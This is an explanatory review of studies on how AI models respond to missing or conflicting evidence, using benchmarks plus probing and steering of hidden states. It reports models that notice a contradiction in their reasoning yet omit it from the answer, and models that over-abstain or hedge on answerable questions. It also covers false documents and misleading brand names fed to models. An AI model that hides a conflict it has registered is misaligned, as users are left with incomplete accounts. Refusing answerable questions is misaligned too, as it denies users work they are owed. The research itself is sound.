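Blur and random words are visible signs of damage, but a false source can be perfectly clear, so a model that judges reliability only by legibility would have no way to detect a deliberate lie. Deng and colleagues tested models on web pages that imitate well-known brands to steal passwords. The models had to identify the brand from a screenshot and the page's code, where the researchers had put the wrong brand name. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

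The tax study is the hardest case to explain on the fourth view. GPT-5 mini was given two conflicting statements of equal authority and told to return null if the facts didn't settle the tax. A sound reasoner would have abstained, but the model almost never did.

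## Whether models register defects they do not report

In the tax study, GPT-5 mini answered almost all the contradictory cases when asked to solve them but flagged most of them when asked to check them. It may have registered the conflicts only when the prompt told it to check for them, or it may have registered them both times and reported them only when asked.

The competing views depend on whether a model registers a defect while it is answering. If it doesn't, the fault lies in its perception or reasoning. If it does and answers anyway, the fault lies in how it turns what it registers into an answer. That would fit either the view that training rewards answers or a badly set confidence threshold. On the fourth view, a model might register a conflict, weigh the sources soundly and still not mention it.

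Asking a model whether the evidence is sound can't show whether it had already registered a defect, because the question may prompt it to check. Researchers therefore examine what the model computes or writes while it tries to answer the original question.

### Probing and steering

A model breaks its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or image, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. *Probing* means training a simple classifier to predict some property of the model's input from these numbers. The classifiers that Ben-Levi and colleagues used to detect mirages were probes.

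Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. The average state is (4, 1) across many questions with missing evidence and (1, 1) across questions with intact evidence. The second number has the same average in both cases, so a probe could ignore it and predict missing evidence whenever the first number is above 2.5. If its predictions are accurate on new questions, the hidden states contain information about whether the evidence is missing.

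The model might not use that information, however. Hidden states also hold incidental details, such as the length of the question, that may have no effect on the answer. *Steering* tests whether a pattern matters by changing it while the model runs:

new state = old state + α × direction

The direction is usually the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, which here is (1, 0). With α at 2, an intact question's state moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which the probe would classify as missing evidence. If the model then abstains, the direction can affect its behavior.

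### Videos that hide the outcome

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) used both methods on missing evidence in *TRAPSBench*. They made 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated physical events, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version. In 202 pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome in the unanswerable version. In another 500, the unanswerable version shows dice tumbling, a seesaw tipping or balls falling through rows of pegs, and the video ends before the outcome is clear. The other 702 pairs keep the video intact and change the question, for instance by asking about a ball of a color that never appears.

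Their score combines three rates:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

On the videos with a wall, GPT-5 Pro answered 80.7% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 1.3% of them. It abstained on 10.7% of the unanswerable ones. Its score was 0.807 × (0.107 − 0.013), or 0.076. Like dual accuracy, this score is zero for a model that always abstains and for one that never does.

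The ordinary prompt describes the model as part of a robot, asks for a brief analysis and a final answer, and doesn't mention abstaining. A second prompt adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient. With this instruction, GPT-5 Pro's recall on the wall videos rose to 82.7% and its score to 0.635, while its accuracy fell by one point.

The table shows averages across the whole benchmark for six of the 16 models.

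| | Recall: ordinary prompt | Recall: "I don't know" allowed | False abstention: ordinary | False abstention: allowed | Score: ordinary | Score: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
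| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35% | 46% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 0.079 | 0.101 |

No model scored higher than 0.292 under the ordinary prompt. Permission to abstain greatly increased recall in the first four models and caused few false abstentions, so these models could tell many of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones. The prompt that gives permission contains no threat, unlike the one in MM-AQA, so permission alone can have a large effect. Gemma also abstained much more often on questions it could have answered.

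Some of the failures under the ordinary prompt may be less serious than they look. The judges counted a hedged guess as an answer, so a guess would have failed even if it came with a warning that a wall blocked the view. A model might also reasonably treat a video that stops early as a request for a prediction.

The models detected defects in the question more easily than defects in the video. Pramono and colleagues report that the difference was typically about fourfold. A question about a nonexistent ball contradicts the video, whereas a wall only hides part of it. But the researchers point out that some of these questions, such as one about the weight of a color, make no sense even without the video, so the result is only weak evidence of how models handle two conflicting sources.

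### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Written reasoning can also show whether a model registers a defect. In TRAPSBench, reasoning helped some models abstain and hindered others. Under the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average recall of 49% with reasoning and 34% without. Qwen3-VL's reasoning version had a lower recall than its ordinary version (29% versus 38%), but the two were trained separately, so reasoning may not be the only cause. GPT-5's recall hardly changed, from 12% with reasoning off to 10% at high effort.

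The researchers then examined about 100 confabulated answers from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% of these answers described things that the video didn't show. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt in 24% of its cases, the highest rate of any model, and then answered anyway.

In about three-quarters of its confabulations, Qwen3-VL wrote nothing to indicate doubt. It may not have registered the defect in those cases, or it may have done so without mentioning it. Only examining the model's hidden states could show which.

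### Reading answerability from hidden states

Pramono and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model whose hidden states are available to researchers. To check that the probes generalized, they trained each one on one part of the benchmark and tested it on another. For example, they trained one probe to detect videos in which a wall hid the outcome, then tested whether it could detect unanswerable questions about intact videos of dice, seesaws and falling balls. Its AUROC on this test was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

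The model had abstained on some of the unanswerable questions, so a probe might just be detecting that the model was about to abstain. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only unanswerable questions that the model had answered, along with their answerable twins. The AUROC for the same combination was 0.87. Across all 12 combinations it ranged from 0.51 to 0.88, compared with 0.57 to 0.91 in the first test. A probe could often use the model's hidden states to tell the two versions apart even when the model had answered the unanswerable one.

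These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose the best of 37 layers for each combination. A probe may also rely on something simpler than whether the evidence is sufficient. For example, a probe on LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, the least accurate of the 16 models, scored a perfect 1.00 in one combination, but such a weak model seems unlikely to judge the evidence perfectly.

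### Steering towards abstention

Pramono and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect behavior by steering models towards abstaining on answerable questions and towards answering unanswerable ones. The table shows abstention rates before and after the strongest steering, averaged over eight combinations of source and target.

| | Prompt | Answerable, pushed towards abstaining | Unanswerable, pushed towards answering |
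|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | "I don't know" allowed | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Ordinary | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | "I don't know" allowed | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Ordinary | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | "I don't know" allowed | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

The push towards abstention had almost no effect on Qwen under the ordinary prompt, but it raised Qwen's abstention rate to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know". Pramono and colleagues suggest that the model has a signal of missing evidence but the ordinary prompt stops the model from expressing it. The ordinary prompt blocked only part of the push's effect in Gemma, and in LLaVA the push worked about equally well under both prompts.

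Every additional abstention on an answerable question is a false abstention. The experiment shows that researchers can make a model abstain more or less often, but not that steering helps it abstain on the right questions. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent a general tendency to hedge. They didn't test whether the model relies on this direction when it abstains without steering.

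There also does not seem to be a single signal for insufficient evidence. In Qwen, the direction from the wall videos raised false abstention on the videos of dice, seesaws and falling balls from 18% to 90%. The direction from the dice, seesaw and ball videos worked well on other videos of the same kind, but raised false abstention on the wall videos only from 0% to 2%. Pramono and colleagues suggest that a wall makes the gap obvious, while a video that ends early still looks complete. This explanation resembles MM-AQA's idea of structural explicitness, and neither has been tested.

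### Judging a question and answering it

A probe or a model can also do well because a benchmark contains clues to which questions are unanswerable. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested this by giving classifiers only the question or only the image. In one set of table problems, researchers had blanked out cells to make questions unanswerable, and a classifier identified those questions from the image alone with 99.7% accuracy. In part of the *Unsolvable Problem Detection* benchmark, where researchers had removed the correct answer choice, a classifier given only the text was right 99.8% of the time. MM-AQA might contain similar clues in its black rectangles and rewritten questions, but He and Chen did not test it.

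He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs. Half are unanswerable, usually because a detail is too small to make out or something blocks the view. They removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. Classifiers that saw only the question or only the image were then right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

He and Chen tested 11 models in two ways. In one test, a model received only the image and the question. In the other, it had to say, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image. The table shows the averages and the results for four of the models.

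| | Unanswerable, recognized when answering | Unanswerable, recognized when judging | Answerable, accepted when answering | Answerable, accepted when judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 100% | 90.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 38.4% |
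| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 100% | 86.0% |

The models recognized far more unanswerable questions when asked to judge whether a question could be answered than when asked to answer it, but they also rejected more answerable ones. When judging, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized almost every unanswerable question, partly because it tended to reject questions in general, including 61.6% of the answerable ones. Subtracting the percentage of answerable questions rejected from the percentage of unanswerable questions recognized gives Haiku a score of 11 points when answering and 37 when judging. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 12 to 80, so it recognized more unanswerable questions mostly because it got better at telling the two kinds apart.

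Qwen3.6-27B had an advantage in this test because He and Chen had used it to check the unanswerable questions and kept only those it was confident were unanswerable. A person who later reviewed 100 test questions found that 93 had correct labels and explanations.

The type of question also affected how often Qwen3.6-27B abstained, though it recognized nearly all the defects in both types. When answering, it abstained on 71% of the unanswerable questions about location but only 13% of those about number. When judging, it recognized the defect in 100% of the location questions and 97% of the number questions. The difference in abstention may arise because a model can always offer a plausible number. However, only 24 of the unanswerable questions were about location.

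### Whether the judgment exists before anyone asks for it

The yes-or-no test could create the same problem as the checking test in the tax study, since the instruction may lead a model to examine the image differently. To address this, He and Chen used the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They found the direction that separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging them, then used it to classify the hidden states just before the model began its reply in ordinary answering.

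The AUROC was 0.90 when the model was answering and 0.92 when it was judging answerability. So the model's hidden states distinguished most of the unanswerable questions even when nobody had asked about answerability. This is stronger evidence that the model registers defects it does not report than the difference between answering and judging is on its own.

The information was even present in the model's scores for the first word of its reply. A simple classifier using these scores was 81% accurate at identifying whether a question was answerable for the 3B model and 87% accurate for the 7B. Similarly, Ferdous found that token probability was usually a better indicator of errors on degraded photographs than stated confidence.

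But the signal may be specific to VAD-R. On TUBench, the benchmark that includes the table problems, a first-word classifier for the 3B model was 50.3% accurate, about the same as guessing. The photographs in VAD-R come from one collection, and a language model wrote all of its questions, so a probe could work well on VAD-R without finding a general signal of missing evidence.

### Training a model to decide first

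He and Chen attribute the gap between judging and answering to training that mostly rewards answers, although they don't test this directly. Their remedy, Rep2Act, trains a model to choose between "answerable" and "unanswerable" before it writes anything else. The choice combines a classifier on the model's hidden states with the model's own scores for the two options. Training then rewards a clear choice and an explanation that agrees with it.

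With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose whether to answer or abstain on 86.3% of questions, up from 56.7%. The 7B version improved from 59.3% to 88.7%. The 3B model abstained on 86% of the questions where it should have, up from 13%, but it also abstained on 13% of the questions it should have answered, up from zero.

In the 3B model, ordinary training with an explicit decision step reached 76.7%. Adding a penalty that pulled the hidden states during answering towards those from judging raised this only to 77.3%. He and Chen got a larger improvement by training the choice itself and making the rest of the response follow from it, which supports the view that the model had useful information but didn't act on it.

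The improvement was much smaller on other benchmarks. The share of correct choices between answering and abstaining rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. The model had mostly learned to recognize the kinds of missing evidence in its training data.

### Contradictions in the reasoning and the answer

VAD-R has no contradictory sources, and most of TRAPSBench's defects are also gaps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared missing objects with contradictions. One of its 272 contradictory webpages and documents asks the model to find the brand of a lipstick, which the product's title gives as MAC and a table on the same page gives as Petansy. In a missing-object task, the model might have to pick up a frying pan that isn't in the picture.

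The researchers ran each task in several ways. The model could respond freely, had to put its reasoning and answer in separate fields, or had to answer yes or no to a direct question about the defect. The table shows how often three of the nine models identified the defect.

| | Free response | Reasoning field | Answer field | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing object** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 44.4% | 39.0% | 34.0% | 90.1% |
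| o3 | 28.2% | 21.1% | 21.8% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.0% | 13.4% | 15.5% | 96.5% |
| **Contradiction** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 44.5% | 7.0% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 25.4% | 40.8% | 5.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.8% | 12.5% | 7.4% | 3.3% |

GPT-4o and o3 mentioned contradictions in their reasoning at least as often as they mentioned missing objects, but they usually left the contradictions out of their answers. They mentioned missing objects about as often in their answers as in their reasoning. Three other strong models showed the same pattern. In these models, the difference in how they treated missing and contradictory evidence therefore arose after they had detected the problem.

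The separate fields probably widened the gap, because a model that has already explained a contradiction in one field may put only "MAC" in the other. When GPT-4o could respond freely, it pointed out the contradiction in 32.4% of cases, far more often than in its answer field. A missing frying pan is harder to leave out of the answer, because the model can't complete the task without a pan.

The models also failed to notice some contradictions. In more than half of cases, GPT-4o and o3 didn't mention the contradiction in their reasoning, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed almost all the contradictions even when asked directly. Yan and colleagues conclude that the stronger models suppress what they notice, while the smaller ones mostly fail to notice. Every page in the contradiction category contained a contradiction, though, so the test doesn't show how often the models would have reported one on a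 page without one.

When the prompt required a clarifying question, o3 and GPT-4o asked about the hidden problem in more than 94% of all tasks. When o3 was free to choose, it asked a question only 14% of the time. The requirement is a hint that something may be unclear, so the 94% result is better evidence that the models can find the problem than that they had already found it without the hint.

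### Newer models and false documents

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on conflicts between a document and what the model already knows, rather than between two supplied sources. The researchers chose questions that every model usually answered correctly and had a language model write documents supporting a wrong answer. They also used two existing sets of false or conflicting documents.

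Each model had to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification meant for the user. Claude mentioned conflicts more often in its justification than in its reasoning. A model that doesn't mention a conflict in its written reasoning may therefore still have registered it.

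Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed it out and still chose the document's answer. In the more common failure, which Luo and colleagues call "silent adoption", the model followed the false document without mentioning a problem. They interpret this as a failure to register the conflict. But they classified these cases from the justification alone, so in some of them the model may have mentioned the conflict only in its reasoning.

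In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet based on the document, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. This is some evidence for the reasoning view, because subtle errors should be harder to recognize. It could also fit the fourth view, since a more plausible document is better evidence that the model's own belief is wrong.

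### Conflicts inside the model

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) also looks for contradictions in hidden states, using images that conflict with common knowledge. A model that answers "yellow" when shown a blue banana may have failed to detect the color, or it may have detected the color but relied on prior knowledge about bananas.

In a test of ten open models on 493 images of objects in unusual colors, a probe could detect the altered color in every model's early layers with an AUROC above 0.86, rising above 0.99 by the middle layers. The signal was about equally clear whether the model favored the color in the image or the expected one. The models had therefore registered the color in most of the cases they got wrong.

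The researchers then ran each model on the blue banana and replaced its hidden states at one layer with those from a yellow banana. This changed the answer from blue to yellow in 60% to 84% of cases, depending on the model, so the information at that layer affects the answer. But the replacement is close to showing the model a yellow banana partway through, so it doesn't explain why the model sometimes ignores a blue one.

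Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that success depended on how strongly the last layer favored the color in the image over the expected color. This is almost true by definition, since they defined success as the last layer favoring the color in the image. Steering raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points, from 83.6% to 87.4% in InternVL2. The probes show that the models registered that the banana was blue, but not that the models registered a conflict with what bananas usually look like.

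In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) studied conflicts between two supplied documents, which are closer to the original puzzle. For example, one document dates the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. They mainly used a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, partly because a small model is less likely to know the answer already.

A direction in the model's hidden states showed which document it was following, with an AUROC of 0.99. The signal was clearest while the model was writing its answer, when its hidden states would naturally differ depending on whether it was writing 1996 or 1989, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. Steering the model along this direction also changed which document it followed. It followed the second document in 51.5% of cases without steering, 74.7% when steered one way and 32.2% when steered the other. Steering along a random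 direction had almost no effect.

A model may follow one document without registering that it contradicts another. The parts of the model that contributed to its choice of document were more active when the documents disagreed than in control prompts, where the documents agreed or there was only one. This is the best evidence that the model registered the disagreement, because it suggests that the model processed conflicting documents differently even when its answer didn't mention the conflict.

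When the prompt asked the model to describe any disagreement before answering, it did so only 35.3% of the time. Whether it would report a conflict was harder to predict, and a different direction, in a later layer, predicted this with an AUROC of 0.77. Assefa and Cho conclude that choosing a source and disclosing a conflict are separate processes.

They then tried steering on 109 cases in which the model had ignored the instruction to describe the conflict. With the strongest method, the model mentioned the conflict in 46 cases but still gave a one-sided answer in 56. In the Pokémon example, the model had originally answered 1989. With a simpler form of steering, it gave both dates and said that the documents did not settle the question.

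The researchers applied this steering only to failures, so they didn't test whether it would also make the model report a conflict when the documents agree. They also didn't test it on a second model. In Gemma 3 1B, even steering the choice of document changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

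## What the right response to conflicting evidence is

Yan and colleagues found that strong models often mention a contradiction in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a good answer should contain, and benchmarks differ on this.

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 annual reports, each with an intact, correct sales table and a note that contradicts it. The table below scores one set of hypothetical responses under three rules.

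| Response | Number | Must abstain | Must mention the conflict | Must give the right figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains and explains the conflict | 20 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Gives the table's figure silently | 40 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gives the table's figure and flags the note | 20 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Reports both figures without choosing | 10 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Gives the note's figure silently | 10 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
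| **Failure rate** | | **80%** | **50%** | **40%** |

Researchers use all three rules. MM-AQA requires the model to abstain, while *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of business search systems, requires it to mention the conflict. In one example, a memo gives a date of October 28 and a website notice changes it to October 29. An answer that gives only October 28 scores 0, and one that reports both dates as a conflict scores 1.

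*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) would call for the current date here, with the old one optional. "October 29" would therefore be a good answer by that standard, but it might score 0 in EnterpriseRAG for ignoring the memo.

A requirement to mention a conflict may not require telling the user about it. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) accept a mention in either the reasoning or the answer, so a model could pass by noting the conflict only in its reasoning.

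### Four responses to four conflicts

The best response depends on why the sources disagree.

| | Abstain | Choose silently | Choose and flag | Report both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outdated figure beside a current one** | Withholds a known answer | Usually enough | Helps a reader who has seen the old figure | Makes a settled question look open |
| **Stray note against an intact table** | Lets any stray claim block an answer | Hides a possible correction | Gives the likelier figure and a reason to check | Gives the note too much weight |
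| **Two equally credible sources** | Safe, but unhelpful without an explanation | Presents a coin toss as fact | Honest, but the choice is arbitrary | Tells the reader all that is known |
| **Matter of opinion** | Withholds useful arguments | Presents one view as fact | Still favors one view | Usually best |

Saying only "I don't know" is rarely the best of the four responses. It makes most sense when the sources are equally credible and the answer has to be a single figure, as in the tax study, where the models could return only an amount or "null".

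Models often choose a side even when they have too little information to settle a conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models such conflicts and the option "Can't be answered", and most models chose a side in the majority of cases. Naming the sources made little difference to how often most of them abstained.

The form of the sources can also affect whether a model abstains. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave models two incompatible specifications and allowed them to answer "uncertain". GPT-5-nano did so about 17% of the time. It abstained often when both specifications were text or formal notation, but rarely when one was a set of worked examples.

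### Whether the note in MM-AQA makes the question unanswerable

The contradictory notes in MM-AQA most resemble a stray note that conflicts with an intact table. In the DETR example, Figure 10 shows the layer's color, but according to the note, the layer is gray in a later revision.

Madhusudhan and colleagues call a question answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer. The argument for their label is that the note is part of the evidence, so no answer has unambiguous support. The model can't look up the later revision or find out who wrote the note. People also normally let a correction override the text it corrects, and an engineer who ignored a note about a changed specification would be careless.

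The case against declining to answer is that the figure is intact and the question is about the figure. A later revision with a gray layer wouldn't change what this version shows. Madhusudhan and colleagues also count a question as unanswerable when competing answers are equally defensible, but an answer based on a figure in the document and one based on an unsourced sentence after the question are rarely equally defensible. If one such sentence made a question unanswerable, anyone could stop a model from answering by adding one.

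For the DETR question, the case against the label is stronger. It would be weaker if the question asked about the current version of the diagram, because the note would then suggest that the figure was out of date. (Madhusudhan and colleagues also list swapped units and currencies as contradictions. The same argument covers those only if the original figure is still legible.)

An answer that mentions the conflict would work under either reading. The model could give the color in Figure 10 and add that, according to the note, a later revision uses gray. MM-AQA gives no credit for such an answer.

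The failure rate depends heavily on which response is labeled correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 37.6% of these items, so its failure rate is 62.4% if abstaining is correct. If following the document is correct, its failure rate is at least 37.6%, because the abstentions count as errors, along with any answers that followed the note.

### Matching the response to the kind of conflict

Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark, CONFLICTS, in which the right response varies with the type of conflict. They collected 458 questions and an average of 9.2 Google results for each. Two annotators independently labeled the type of conflict and discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed their labels.

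| Type | Questions | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarize the views neutrally |
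| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the current answer, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source |

None of the expected responses to conflicting evidence is to abstain. A conflict between two equally credible sources on a historical fact would fall under the category of conflicting opinions or research, where the model should report both sides.

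A response can contain the right answer and still handle conflicting evidence incorrectly. One response to the *Prison Break* question gave the correct premiere date and then the false date from another page, as if both were true. Cattan and colleagues therefore scored whether a response contained the right answer separately from whether it behaved as expected. On the 228 questions with a single right answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning included that answer 90.8% of the time but behaved as expected only about 77% of the time (calculated from the published results by type).

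The researchers then tested whether a model responds better when it takes the type of conflict into account. In the two-step version, the model classified the conflict, then answered using that classification. In the one-step version, it did both in a single response. In a third version, the researchers gave it the correct type. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning behaved as expected.

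| | Ordinary prompt | One step | Two steps | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2% | 78.8% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 71.0% | 74.7% | 90.1% |

Classifying the conflict first doubled the success rate on disputed topics, where the model had often presented only one view or strongly favored one. But it made the model slightly worse when the sources agreed. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of the model's failures and found that it often hedged or listed several answers unnecessarily, when there was no conflict or when one answer was out of date.

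Across the six models, the two-step prompt improved behavior by an average of 9 points, and giving the models the correct type improved it by 24. A language model scored the responses, and it agreed with people on 89 of 100.

Much of the remaining difficulty is identifying the type of conflict. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated that part of the test on 406 of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 61.3% correctly and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash 70.0%. More reasoning didn't help either model. Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 fast classifiers and found that publication dates had no measurable effect on their decisions, although a date is the most obvious clue that information is outdated. The benchmark has too few cases of misinformation to show how well any system recognizes it.

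### Scoring each claim against each source

In a long report, a model might acknowledge one conflict and ignore another. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, therefore score individual claims. A language model splits the report into claims and labels each source as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is contested if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both:

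CS-C = contested claims / all claims

CS-R = average over claims of [contradicting sources / (supporting + contradicting sources)]

Suppose a report claims that third-quarter sales were $4.2 million, which the table supports and the note contradicts. It also claims that the company makes shoes, which one source supports and none contradicts. CS-C is then 1/2, and CS-R is (1/2 + 0)/2, or 0.25.

The model can improve its score by writing that the table gives $4.2 million while a note gives $3.6 million. Each source supports part of that sentence, and Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, so the claim is no longer contested. But if the software splits the sentence into two claims, one for each figure, both may count as contested, and reporting the conflict would then worsen the score.

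This problem makes one of Liu and colleagues' main results hard to interpret. They asked three models to write reports from conflicting web pages on 100 disputed topics. When the models had no instruction about conflict, roughly half the claims were contested. A detailed instruction to hedge, attribute claims and point out disagreements lowered CS-C only from 0.513 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised it from 0.539 to 0.558 for Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have produced more separately attributed claims, which their method penalizes. The reports may therefore have improved more than the scores did.

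On ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 claims with sources, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90% of the conflicts and raised false alarms on about 2% of the claims without a conflict.

Conflict warnings can also help a model correct its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% correctly using search results, 86.8% with a general instruction to consider the evidence, and 89.0% after a warning about specific conflicts. Where the detector had found a conflict, the warning led the model to correct 37 of 50 wrong answers and to change 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one published example, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several pages contradicted it. ConflictScore gives every source equal weight, so it doesn't distinguish a stray note from an audited table.

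### Sorting cases before answering

*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) treats conflict as a separate category from missing evidence. Its system sorts each case into "answer", "refuse" or "conflict" before the model writes anything.

One study took 2,391 questions with supporting documents and replaced the names in them with invented ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory. It then paired each question with three sets of five documents. One set included the supporting document, another had only irrelevant documents, and the third included two versions of the supporting document with different answers. Nothing makes either version more credible, so the right response is clearly to abstain or report both answers. The right response is less clear in the dispute over MM-AQA's notes.

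The researchers compared prompts with probes on the hidden states of 16 open models. The table shows the share of each kind of case that three of the models sorted correctly. The prompt figures are averages over four prompts.

| | Answer: prompt | Answer: probe | Refuse: prompt | Refuse: probe | Conflict: prompt | Conflict: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 41% | 86% | 97% | 93% | 44% | 90% |
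| gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 69% | 94% | 93% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 85% | 66% | 87% | 76% | 94% |

When prompted, the first two models recognized missing evidence far more often than conflicting evidence, as in the original pattern. Qwen3-4B did slightly better on conflicts. OLMo also failed to answer most of the questions it could have answered, so its 97% partly reflects a general tendency to decline. Most of the other models either answered almost everything regardless of the prompt or declined too often.

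The probes reached an overall accuracy of up to 91%. Treating conflict as its own category, instead of only choosing between answering and declining, also reduced the average share of faulty cases the probes would have let through from 12.7% to 10.4%.

These results may not carry over to ordinary documents. Every conflict in the test consists of two nearly identical passages, and a probe could learn to detect the duplication. Huq and colleagues found that a classifier based on word counts did little better than chance, but such a classifier isn't designed to compare passages. The system also labels every disagreement "conflict", whether it involves an outdated figure or a dispute between experts, so the label alone wouldn't determine how the model should respond to the user.

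### Stating both sources

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) studies conflicts between a supplied text and the model's own knowledge. It argues that no fixed rule for choosing between the two can work everywhere, because the best choice depends on how often the supplied text is right.

They score a right answer as +1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0, and multiply the average by 100. With Qwen3.5-35B, a method that mostly follows the text scored 70.5 when the text was right and −63.9 when it was wrong. Astute RAG, which relies more on the model's memory, scored 40.1 and −8.4. If 90% of texts are right, following the text is better:

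0.9 × 70.5 + 0.1 × (−63.9) ≈ 57

0.9 × 40.1 + 0.1 × (−8.4) ≈ 35

If only half are right, the scores are about 3 and 16, and relying on memory is better.

In one system, the model first writes down what it learned in training about the question, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each statement is. The model then writes an answer that gives the text's claims, its own information from training, and whether the two conflict. If the user needs a single answer, another component estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct and abstains if none is above 50%.

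The user can tell the system what share of texts to expect to be right, π. The system adjusts the probability of any answer that comes from the text:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log[π/(1 − π)] − log[π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the share in the training data, 0.25. The system would normally abstain when an answer has a 40% probability. If the user sets π to 0.75, the answer's odds rise ninefold, from 2:3 to 6:1, or 86%, and the system gives the answer. This calculation adds evidence to a prior, like the additive rule that Barua and colleagues fitted to models' choices, but here the user can set the prior.

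Pham Van and Tran tested the system on 675 questions, each with four versions of the supplied facts. With Qwen, it scored 45.3 overall, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. When the supplied facts were wrong, an ordinary system using Qwen gave a wrong answer without a warning in 69.2% of cases, compared with 11.1% for the new system. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 26.4% to 14.1%.

The new system also warned of a conflict in 12.7% of cases with correct facts when it used Qwen, and in 14.2% when it used Llama. These false warnings matter most when errors are rare. With Qwen, the system flagged 76.9% of the cases with wrong facts. At these rates, if one text in 20 were wrong, 1,000 texts would produce about 38 correct warnings and 121 false ones, so about three-quarters of the warnings would be false. If half the texts were wrong, about one warning in seven would be false.

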